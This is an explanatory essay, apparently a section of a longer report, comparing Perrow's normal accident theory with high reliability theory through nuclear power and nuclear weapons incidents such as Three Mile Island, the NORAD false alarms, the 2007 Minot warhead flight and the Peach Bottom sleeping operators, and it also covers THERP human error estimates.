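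Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) separated two properties that the article had combined. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that the people in charge cannot see or quickly understand. It often arises where one component does two jobs, so its failure causes trouble in two places at once. On an assembly line, by contrast, a breakdown stops the next station and everyone can see why. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two ..." (Perrow, quoted by UNIDIR).

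Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, since escaping water flows predictably downhill, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since most of its problems can wait. Perrow classed nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning as both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled systems need an immediate response that someone at the centre has fixed in advance. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well.

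Nuclear plants are clearly both complex in Perrow's sense and tightly coupled. They have a thousand or more valves, nobody can look into the core, and decay heat must be removed without delay. Whether weapons fit this description depends on how they are deployed. A bomb locked in a bunker is neither very complex nor tightly coupled, but thousands of weapons on alert are both, because they depend on crews who must use radars, satellites and computers to agree within minutes whether an attack has begun.

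### Three Mile Island

Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactor at Unit 2. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, called feedwater, boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which held both water and steam, kept the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's water from boiling. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a method that normally worked.

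Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March, the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a filtering unit. Such leaks had happened at least twice before. The turbine shut down, the reactor's pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressuriser opened to let off steam, as designed.

| Time after the pumps stopped | In the plant | In the control room |
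|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop and the chain reaction stops | |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A light shows that the power holding the valve open is off, so the crew assume it has closed |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block both of their lines | An operator notices the pumps and misses two lights for the valves, one of them under a maintenance tag |
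| 1¾ minutes | The steam generators boil dry | |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts by itself, at about 1,000 gallons a minute | The pressuriser level keeps rising |
| 4½ minutes | Injection drops below 100 gallons a minute | The crew have cut it back because they think the system is overfull |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil, and the steam pushes more water into the pressuriser | The level rises further |
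| 8 minutes | Feedwater reaches the steam generators | An operator finds the closed valves and opens them |
| 11 minutes | Escaped water collects in the bottom of the reactor building | An alarm reports it, and nobody connects it with the relief valve |
| 74 to 101 minutes | Forced flow through the core stops | The crew turn off the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam |
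| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | The crew close a backup valve |
| 2 hours 48 minutes | As much as two-thirds of the core stands above the water | Radiation alarms are sounding |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Full injection resumes, for 18 minutes | The station manager declares a general emergency four minutes later |

The crew cut the injection because their training had taught them to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, or "going solid". Without the pressuriser's cushion of steam, pressure is hard to control and pipes may break. Their instruments also gave contradictory readings, with low pressure suggesting a leak and a high pressuriser level suggesting plenty of water. The plant's technical superintendent, who arrived 45 minutes into the accident, had never seen the two together. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one operator later said he would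 have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, over a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system. Full injection would have supplied three times the water lost, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of it. Perrow believed in 1981 that the core had been damaged without melting. Inspections later in the decade showed that about half of it had melted, although the building contained nearly all the radioactive material.

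### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. The operators there also saw the pressuriser filling and cut the injection. But the reactor was at only 9% of full power, and they soon found the valve and bypassed it.

Perrow describes how Babcock & Wilcox failed to send out a safety warning until after the accident at Three Mile Island. The company had sent an engineer called Kelly to investigate an earlier incident. The operators' reaction worried him, and he wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with the same equipment. His superior, Dunn, took up the proposal. It went to the customer service division for review, and months passed. One of the engineers' colleagues finally met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager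 said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant.

A second warning, from the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer Carlyle Michelson, was no more effective. His analysis showed how a rising pressuriser level could mislead operators into depriving the core of cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had his report in November 1977, and Babcock & Wilcox had it in April 1978. Two months before the accident, the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

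The President's Commission saw a failure of communication. Perrow preferred the manager's explanation that the memo had low priority among many urgent ones. Power companies were sending the regulator some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a good way of sorting them. The advice was also less obviously right then than it looks now. Some of the company's experts feared that continued injection would make the system go solid. Some months after the accident, another plant followed the new instructions and they proved dangerous, so the company moved them back towards the old ones.

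This is a good defence of the people involved, but it weakens Perrow's claim that a normal accident is unforeseeable. Michelson foresaw it, and the crew at Davis-Besse had been through most of it. The industry lacked a way of picking out the report that mattered, which is hard to build but not impossible. Blandford and May find that all three major reactor accidents had precursors, often at another site or in another country. Companies more often adopted lessons that also made operations more efficient than lessons that required immediate spending to avoid an uncertain disaster.

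### High reliability theory

In the 1980s a group based at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some organisations run hazardous technology for years with hardly any serious accidents. They studied two US Navy aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and the management of an electricity grid. They also studied the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, where the political scientist Paul Schulman found that departments with different views of what might go wrong had to negotiate changes with each other. He thought the disagreement was useful because it kept staff from settling on one mistaken picture of the plant.

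Leaders in all the organisations wanted both safety and performance and consistently said so. The organisations trained constantly, took small failures seriously and duplicated important tasks. On a carrier, for example, at least three people help set the gear that stops a landing aircraft. Authority also shifted to whoever knew most, so even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, is the main engineering critique of both schools. They point out that the sailor only has the authority to abort a landing, which is nearly always safe because the aircraft can go round again and there is little other traffic. The high reliability researchers also watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences.

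A reactor crew is in a roughly similar position, since shutting down is usually the safe choice, although the crew must still manage the decay heat. An officer who sees missiles on a warning screen has no such choice. If he dismisses a real attack, his country may lose the weapons it meant to retaliate with, and passing on a false alarm may start a war. The always/never requirement removes the safe choice that makes the sailor's authority work.

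### How Sagan tested the two theories

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested high reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour high reliability theory, because the nuclear forces had money, strict discipline and leaders who knew what a failure would mean, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Evidence for Perrow's theory from these forces would therefore be stronger than the same evidence from a badly run chemical plant.

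With no catastrophe to study, Sagan looked for near misses in archives that, according to Princeton University Press, were formerly classified. If high reliability theory is right, these records should show backups catching failures, officers reporting them honestly, and the organisation changing in response. If Perrow's theory is right, they should show backups that turn out not to be independent, reports that protect their writers, and failures that recur.

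One of his cases occurred on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when operators at a New Jersey radar station reported that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two events, either of which would have been harmless alone. The alarm ended when no missile landed.

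### The Thule bomber

The United States watched for Soviet missiles with a large radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, would have to work out whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed. So from 1961 the command kept a B-52 flying nearby to look at the base and report.

The arrangement soon proved useful. One night in November 1961, headquarters lost all its links to the warning system, according to a Nuclear Age Peace Foundation list of mishaps drawn largely from Sagan's book. The links were supposed to be independent, so a chance failure of all of them seemed very unlikely. Bomber crews started their engines. The B-52 near Thule then got through to the base and reported that nothing had happened. All the lines had run through a single relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

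On 21 January 1968, seat cushions placed near a heating vent caught fire aboard a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs. The crew baled out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from Thule Air Base in Greenland. The high explosive in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear detonation. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert the next day.

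Sagan asked what headquarters would have seen if one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the radar. Both the radar and the bomber would have gone silent, and sensors that the Air Force had installed at the base to detect nuclear explosions would have reported one. Planners expected exactly this pattern from a surprise attack, but the aircraft meant to rule out a false alarm would have caused it.

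The scenario needs an unlikely event, such as a failure of one-point safety, and other radars would also have shown clear skies. Still, the planners had apparently never considered the scenario, because they thought of the bomber as an observer and forgot that it was also carrying bombs.

### False warnings in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching (National Security Archive). The same warning appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

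Officials told reporters that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Staff had been using software that simulated an attack to test a computer, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

The next serious false alarm came on 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles in flight, normally "000". That night some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages showed two missiles from submarines and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

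NORAD kept the system running to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, reports that this time the military stopped the alarm before it led to a conference call, although some crews again ran to their bombers and started the engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip and a badly designed message. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests, and that another malfunction might well cause another false alert. He relied on "human safeguards", meaning the people who read the data.

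The best-known story about these alarms is less reliable than the rest. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking the president in November 1979 when he learned that the attack was not real. In notes that came out later, Brzezinski's military assistant mentioned a similar night in June 1980. Brzezinski may have merged two alarms, and the call may not have happened as he described it.

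Sagan read these alarms as normal accidents. A computer used for both tests and live warning had let test data leak into the live warnings, as at the New Jersey radar in 1962. He also objected to how officials explained the alarms. They blamed a faulty chip or a wrong tape, which can be replaced, but a command system that lets one bad chip send crews to their bombers needs a redesign. Perrow had made the same complaint about Babcock & Wilcox, which blamed Three Mile Island on one valve and the operators. He thought managers prefer such explanations because they can fix a single fault and keep the system. This habit is among the strongest parallels between the two sectors, because two unrelated organisations settled on the same kind of convenient explanation.

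NORAD had learned something by June 1980, when its fighters stayed on the ground. But neither side could control how the other would react. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American crews going on alert and do the same, a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

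### The Soviet and Russian record

Almost all of Sagan's evidence is American. Pavel Podvig, who tracks Russia's nuclear forces, collected what is known about the Soviet side and described it in 2026. His collection includes a Soviet training-tape incident in 1978, when officers at an early-warning centre were showing a visiting party boss how the system worked, and the better-known false alarm of 1983.

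Soviet nuclear weapons accidents follow a different pattern from American ones. As far as anyone knows, Soviet bombers did not fly with nuclear weapons except for tests, so the Soviet record has no bomber crashes like those at Goldsboro and Thule. Most of the accidents happened in the navy, which lost three submarines with 25 weapons on board. In September 1976 a missile caught fire at a base in the Far East, and an explosion threw its warhead into the bay. Two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967. Podvig left out some incidents for which he had only spoken accounts, so the true number of accidents is probably higher.

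The similar training-tape incidents support Perrow, since two rival organisations had built the same weakness into their warning systems. The lack of comparable Soviet bomber crashes counts against any strong version of his theory. Both countries had hydrogen bombs and long-range bombers, but the Soviet Union avoided this class of accident by leaving the bombs on the ground. The Americans flew them because they feared that a surprise attack would destroy bombers at their bases. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* makes the general point that such protection against attack raised the risk of accidents. Podvig concludes that sensible command procedures, and the assumption that a surprise attack is very unlikely, can do a lot to prevent the worst outcomes.

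### How backups can make things worse

High reliability theorists recommend redundancy, the use of backups, but Perrow and Sagan distrust it. Backups work well against random failures. If two independent parts each fail once in a hundred tries, both will fail together once in ten thousand. But backups are often less independent than they look.

The emergency feedwater system at Three Mile Island had several pumps and two lines, but someone had closed the valves on both lines for the same routine test and probably never reopened them. The 1961 warning links shared a relay station. Perrow worried about plants whose reactor building could withstand an aircraft crash but whose pipes and auxiliary buildings could not, because one crash might destroy both the main and backup cooling. He mentions a Strategic Air Command bomber that was flying straight towards a nuclear plant in Michigan when it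 crashed two miles short. Its base had routinely told pilots to avoid the plant, but they routinely flew over it.

People can also be poor backups for each other, because each may leave the job to the rest. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana after several teams in a row had failed to make the checks that would have revealed the warheads. Many organisations could also have passed on the warnings before Three Mile Island, including the regulator, the manufacturer and various research institutes. Perrow attributes their silence to competing priorities, but each could also assume that another would speak up, which can't have helped.

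The third problem is that a backup may encourage people to take more risk. According to Leveson and colleagues, managers launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in 1986 partly because each joint in its boosters had a second seal, but the cold disabled both seals. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had a similar effect on a smaller scale. It allowed the reactor to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the company money but made the plant depend on a type of valve that had already failed at least eleven times elsewhere. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for the reactor to shut down whenever the turbine did.

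Backups can still be useful. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended because satellites and radars, which work on different principles and did not share the faulty computer, showed no missiles. But Leveson and colleagues argue that redundancy is one of the weaker and more expensive ways to make a system safe, and that designers should first try to remove the hazard or loosen the coupling. Keeping bombs off aircraft in peacetime, for example, removes a hazard and also loosens the coupling.

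### Can evidence refute either theory?

Leveson and colleagues think both schools define their terms too loosely to settle the argument. Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners in his most dangerous group, although airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing in a mild group, although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity and tight coupling partly by its accident record, which would make the theory circular.

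The comparison with nuclear weapons is a little unfair to Perrow, because a normal accident need not be the worst one possible, and the 32 Broken Arrows are accidents by any ordinary standard. But the criticism that he should have sorted designs rather than whole industries is hard to answer, and his own article supports it. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while those in other firms' designs took 15 or 30, so some plants in the same industry are far more tightly coupled than others.

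High reliability theory has a similar weakness. Researchers chose organisations with good records and looked for common features, without checking whether organisations with bad records shared them. Air traffic control is also a doubtful example of success in a tightly coupled system, because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart to give controllers time to correct mistakes. And if a high reliability organisation has a disaster, defenders of the theory can always say that it had stopped being one.

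Leveson and colleagues add that both schools confuse reliability with safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part did what its designers had specified. Its legs vibrated normally as they unfolded, and the software interpreted this as touchdown and cut the engines. More reliable parts would not have prevented the crash. The same could be said of the bomb that parachuted down at Goldsboro, because much of its arming sequence worked as it would have in war.

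Perrow once made a numerical prediction about American nuclear power. He counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in its early years and expected about sixteen more in the next 400 reactor-years, or one every 25 reactor-years. American plants have since run for well over 4,000 reactor-years, so at his predicted rate, they would have had more than 160. None has had another core meltdown. But Perrow never defined a near accident, and a broad enough definition would probably produce 160 cases.

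No length of safe operation can therefore disprove the claim that accidents will happen "sooner or later". Narrower claims are easier to test. Engineers can check whether two backups share a cable, and historians can check whether an organisation changed after a near miss, as Sagan did. His results fit Perrow's theory better than its rival, at least for the American forces. He concluded that those who think nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, without appealing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

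Ending airborne alert after the Thule crash loosened the coupling, and only two of the 32 Broken Arrows came later. That fits the idea that accidents depend heavily on how a force operates, though it can't separate the effect of looser coupling from the simpler effect of keeping bombs on the ground, where they can't fall from aircraft.

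## Human error in control rooms and missile crews

Perrow and Sagan both thought officials blame individuals too readily, and statistics on human error encourage the habit. Elise Rowan's chapter in Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015) cites estimates that people contributed to 70–90% of accidents in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. It also cites the psychologist Erik Hollnagel's point that people build, run and maintain every system, so anyone who looks for a human in the chain of events will find one. These percentages are therefore less informative than the kinds of error people made.

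### Slips, mistakes, violations and decline

A slip is a failure to carry out a familiar task properly, such as skipping a step or dropping something. In 1980 a technician at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile, and the explosion that followed threw the warhead out of the silo. A mistake is a wrong decision, often based on a misdiagnosis. The Three Mile Island operators made a mistake when they cut the cooling water, as did the radar crew in New Jersey who took a test tape for an attack in 1962.

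A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule by someone who usually means no harm. If colleagues copy it until it becomes normal practice, standards have declined, and workers may no longer know they are breaking a rule. The workers at Japan's Tokaimura fuel plant were following a shortcut of this kind when they caused a fatal criticality accident in 1999.

Better equipment can prevent many slips, and better training and instruments can prevent many mistakes. Decline is harder to correct because the people who would have to report it see nothing unusual.

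### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the US Air Force was retiring its advanced cruise missiles. Technicians at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota replaced the nuclear warheads with harmless payloads, and B-52s carried the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber had a rack, called a pylon, under each wing, and each pylon held six missiles.

The Air Force's inquiry, Raaberg's *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads* (2007), found that the trouble began with the schedule. Planners had chosen two pylons, G2203 and G2377, but then replaced G2203 with another, which technicians prepared for the flight. The printed schedule showed the change, but supervisors ignored it and worked from slides kept by a very junior airman. The slides still listed G2203, and a week later the error passed from them into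 the base's official schedule.

On 29 August a team therefore went to fetch a pylon that still held six nuclear warheads. Missiles with and without warheads look the same from outside, so the procedures required several groups to check the payload. The table combines Raaberg's account with the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007) and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

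| Safeguard | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the shelter | Two people shine a flashlight into a small window on each missile and read the label, which takes about 45 minutes in all | The team left with the pylon after about 22 minutes, and a tow driver saw nobody using a flashlight |
| Signs | Staff mark every pylon of inert missiles | G2377 had two paper signs, and nobody asked why G2203 had none |
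| A warning by telephone | A maintenance supervisor says that G2203 has never been through her shop, and her colleague follows this up | He looks at another schedule and a whiteboard, decides the move is correct and doesn't call her back |
| Towing | The driver checks the payload before hitching up | The driver hitched up without checking |
| Permission to move | The munitions controller looks up the pylon in a database | The controller, whom nobody had trained to do this, gave permission without looking |
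| Handover at the aircraft | The crew chief checks the payloads | The crew chief accepted them unchecked |
| Inspection before flight | The navigator checks all twelve missiles | The navigator checked one, on the pylon with the inert missiles |
| Aircraft commander | The commander confirms the inspection and records it | The commander did neither |

The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. The next morning it flew 1,400 miles to Barksdale, where, according to *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, it sat on the ramp for nine hours. That evening the Barksdale ground crew checked the missiles as the rules required and found the warheads, which had been missing for 36 hours without anyone knowing.

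The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, but in an emergency they could have dropped them without knowing what they were. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell told the Senate committee that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons had always been in the hands of American airmen. The committee's chairman, Carl Levin, replied that it mattered that the pilots did not know they had the weapons.

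The eight successive failures had common causes. Almost everyone believed the missiles were inert, and several of the shortcuts were habits. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews had begun hitching up trailers during the inspection to save time. A sheet of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones that once marked inert missiles. Crews had stopped using signed handovers with serial numbers for bomber weapons, although they still used them for the warheads of land-based missiles. Some airmen did not think that "verify" meant looking, and the navigator said that crews had learned to check only a sample.

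### Dismissals and reviews

Raaberg told the Senate committee that about 25 people had failed in a duty. The Air Force removed seven leaders, including Minot's wing commander and a group commander at each base. It temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear work and punished 13 under military law.

Air Force spokesmen called the flight an isolated incident involving a few airmen. Senator John Warner said this was hard to reconcile with the long-term decline in discipline that the same investigation described. Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff who led the Defense Science Board's review, looked back to 1992, when the Air Force dissolved Strategic Air Command and placed the bombers in a command that mainly fought conventional wars. Officials had received credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade and had done little that lasted.

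In March 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, ordered an inquiry into a second blunder. The military had mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies containing the devices that arm and fuse nuclear warheads. Admiral Kirkland Donald, the head of the Navy's reactor programme, found the same erosion of standards and weak oversight behind both events. In June Gates accepted the resignations of the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top officer, Michael Moseley. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), Gates said that the Taiwan incident "clearly was the trigger", although the Hoover Institution essay presents their removal as his response to the flight.

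Gates also appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary. Its first report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), recommended putting all nuclear bombers and missiles under one command, and the Air Force announced such a command that October. According to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009), the second report found inattention among senior officials across the Defense Department but judged the Navy a credible steward.

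The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objected that Schlesinger's panel had moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. The objection has some merit, because a navigator can inspect twelve missiles regardless of the Pentagon's views on deterrence. But the neglect Schlesinger described helps explain why so few people at Minot and Barksdale had much practice with live weapons.

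Inspectors had not foreseen the problem. Minot had passed most of its major nuclear inspections since 1996, and Raaberg found only one hint in the records. Two months before the flight, a sergeant on the shelter team had failed a surprise test of the same missile check that his team later skipped. Welch told senators that inspections had become too narrow to show whether a unit was ready (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*). About three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board recommended fewer inspections (Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*).

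### Asleep at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania power station with two working reactors, is a civilian example of tolerated rule-breaking. On 24 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that control room operators were sleeping on duty. A week later, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the NRC ordered the company running the plant to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

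The NRC found that, for at least five months, operators and even shift supervisors had at times slept or been inattentive on duty, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. They had also left the control room area unattended, played video games and read things unrelated to the job, according to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes sleeping on shift as a deliberate practice that managers knew about and tolerated. The supervisor slept too, so it can't be explained as a lapse of attention. The NRC was slightly more cautious, writing that all levels of plant management "either knew or should have known". It proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine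 of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It had never fined individual operators before. The plant stayed shut for two years.

Outsiders exposed both habits. A tip to the regulator revealed the one at Peach Bottom, and a ground crew from another base discovered the other after the Minot flight. A separate agency closed Peach Bottom, whereas the Air Force investigated itself, with the Pentagon's inspector general observing.

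The civil regulator, the NRC, was not always so strict. On 12 February 2008, the day of the Senate hearing on the Minot flight, it closed its case on security guards who had napped at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. It issued a "White" finding, the second-lowest of its four grades, and imposed no fines.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor head

The closest civilian parallel to the decline at Minot is Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1977. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a hole in the lid about the size of an American football. Boric acid, which is present in the reactor water and absorbs neutrons, had leaked through the crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure.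 The lining was designed to resist corrosion, not to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge.

Warning signs had appeared at the plant for years. From 1999, rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors in the reactor building, and staff had to change them every day or two instead of once a month. During the 2000 refuelling, they photographed rust-red deposits running down from the lid, cleaned off some of them and restarted the reactor. Engineers had first proposed in 1990 to cut larger inspection openings around the lid, but managers kept postponing the work. Many at the plant believed that boric acid on such a hot surface would stay dry and do little harm.

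The NRC had asked operators in 2001 to look for cracks in such nozzles by the end of the year, but let Davis-Besse wait until February. The company later paid a fine of $5.45 million, then a record, and another $28 million to avoid prosecution over false statements its staff had made to the regulator. The reactor was out of service for two years.

At both Minot and Davis-Besse, people misread a visible sign because they thought they already knew what it meant. Staff at Davis-Besse treated the clogged filters as a maintenance nuisance, and the team at Minot took an unmarked pylon for an inert one. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was likely to be found eventually because corrosion accumulates. Crews at Minot may have skipped the same checks many times with inert missiles, but a skipped check leaves no trace, and nobody would have found out without the mix-up over the schedule.

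### Two exam scandals in 2014

In January 2014 Air Force agents investigating illegal drugs found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting each other exam answers. The Air Force took 92 officers off duty, nearly half the launch officers at the base, for cheating or knowing about it. Nine commanders lost their posts, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

The officers took written tests every month on launch procedures, codes and their weapon system. The pass mark was 90%, and most could probably have reached it without cheating. But commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so anything below 100% could hurt a career. Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, concluded that they had cheated to get perfect scores rather than to pass.

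The Navy announced its own cheating scandal a few weeks later. Senior sailors who taught reactor operation at Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing the answers to the exam that qualified them to supervise a training reactor. One sailor reported it after a colleague offered him the answers. The Navy implicated 78 people and expelled at least 34. The cheating had begun by 2007, so it was already happening in Admiral Donald's reactor programme when he criticised the Air Force for lacking "a critical self-assessment culture".

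Both testing regimes relied on written exams that reused questions, so old answers remained useful. Both also gave people who worked closely together a strong reason to help each other, since a failed exam left the others with more shifts to cover. At Malmstrom the scores had also stopped being informative, because a commander cannot tell who knows the procedures if everyone gets 100%. The Air Force afterwards stopped recording scores and marked the tests only as pass or fail.

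This pair is a useful comparison because one organisation ran missiles and the other reactors, but both are military, so it does not compare weapons with civil power. The Malmstrom cheating came to light more than four years after the new nuclear command began work, which suggests that inattention by senior leaders was at most part of the Air Force's problem.

### Putting numbers on human error

Human reliability analysis, the attempt to calculate how often people will fail at a task, began with nuclear weapons. In 1952 analysts at Sandia included human error in a classified study of an aircraft's nuclear weapon system. They assumed about one error in a hundred actions on the ground and twice that rate in the air. In the early 1960s Alan Swain, a psychologist at Sandia, and his colleagues developed this into the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. The government's Reactor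 Safety Study of 1975 used it for power plants, and in 1983 Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook on it for the NRC.

The analyst first divides a task into steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up a basic error rate for each. The probability of missing an item on a short checklist, for example, is about 0.001. The analyst then adjusts the rates for stress, experience and the layout of the controls, accounts for the chance that someone will notice an error in time, and combines the results in an event tree.

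The most useful part of THERP for the cases above is its treatment of dependence. Two checkers, like other backups, may not be independent, since the second may trust the first or share the same false belief. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second checker fails if the first has failed. At high dependence, the formula is (1 + *N*) / 2, where *N* is the second checker's ordinary error rate. If each checker, working alone, would miss a wrong label once in a hundred times, the second would miss about half of the wrong labels that the first missed.

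| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the second checker also misses | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

When a second check is highly dependent on the first, it only halves the risk. The Defense Science Board counted four groups that should have verified the payload at Minot. If each group had a 1% error rate and worked independently, all four would fail once in 100 million times. If each were highly dependent on the one before, all four would fail about once in 780 times (0.01 × 0.505³). The 1% rate is illustrative and optimistic, since the handbook assumes that someone checking another person's routine work misses about one error in ten, even with a written list.

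Some analysts have been far more optimistic than the handbook. Rowan's chapter in Ahn and colleagues describes an analysis of a navy procedure that assumed, without any evidence, that a well-trained operator had a one-in-a-million chance of error at the first step. Newer methods pay more attention to the circumstances that lead people to make errors, but researchers have yet to test many of them against real performance. Rowan also found that American weapon assessments include human error in manufacture, assembly and testing, but perhaps not errors made after deployment, such as those at Minot.

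THERP suits slips best, because an analyst can count how often people skip a step. It is weaker on misdiagnosis and is of little use for violations, since no table gives the probability that a whole shift will decide to sleep on duty.

### Screening the staff

Both sectors try to keep unsuitable people away from dangerous work. In the American forces, anyone who handles or guards nuclear weapons must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. Officials examine the person's background, health and conduct, and supervisors and medical staff then watch for changes. The NRC requires power companies to check the background of anyone with unescorted access to a plant, assess them psychologically, test them at random for drugs and alcohol, and train supervisors to notice odd behaviour. Military rules also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, while a plant worker may do many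 jobs alone.

In the mid-1970s the American forces withdrew certification from about 5,000 people a year, out of nearly 120,000. It is hard to say whether that is reassuring, because the programme was finding people with problems but had already certified all of them.

Screening can also fail through simple administrative errors. Barksdale failed an inspection in 2005 partly because uncertified aircrew had handled nuclear code documents. People who may lose their jobs by admitting to depression or heavy drinking also have a reason to keep quiet. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who studied insider threats, counted the belief that background checks are foolproof among the most dangerous assumptions a manager can make.

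Screening looks mainly for individuals who differ from their colleagues. It would not have identified the operators at Peach Bottom or the crews at Minot, because they were behaving like the people around them.

### People as the last safeguard

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later put the odds at about fifty-fifty, but the satellite system was new, ground radars showed nothing, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

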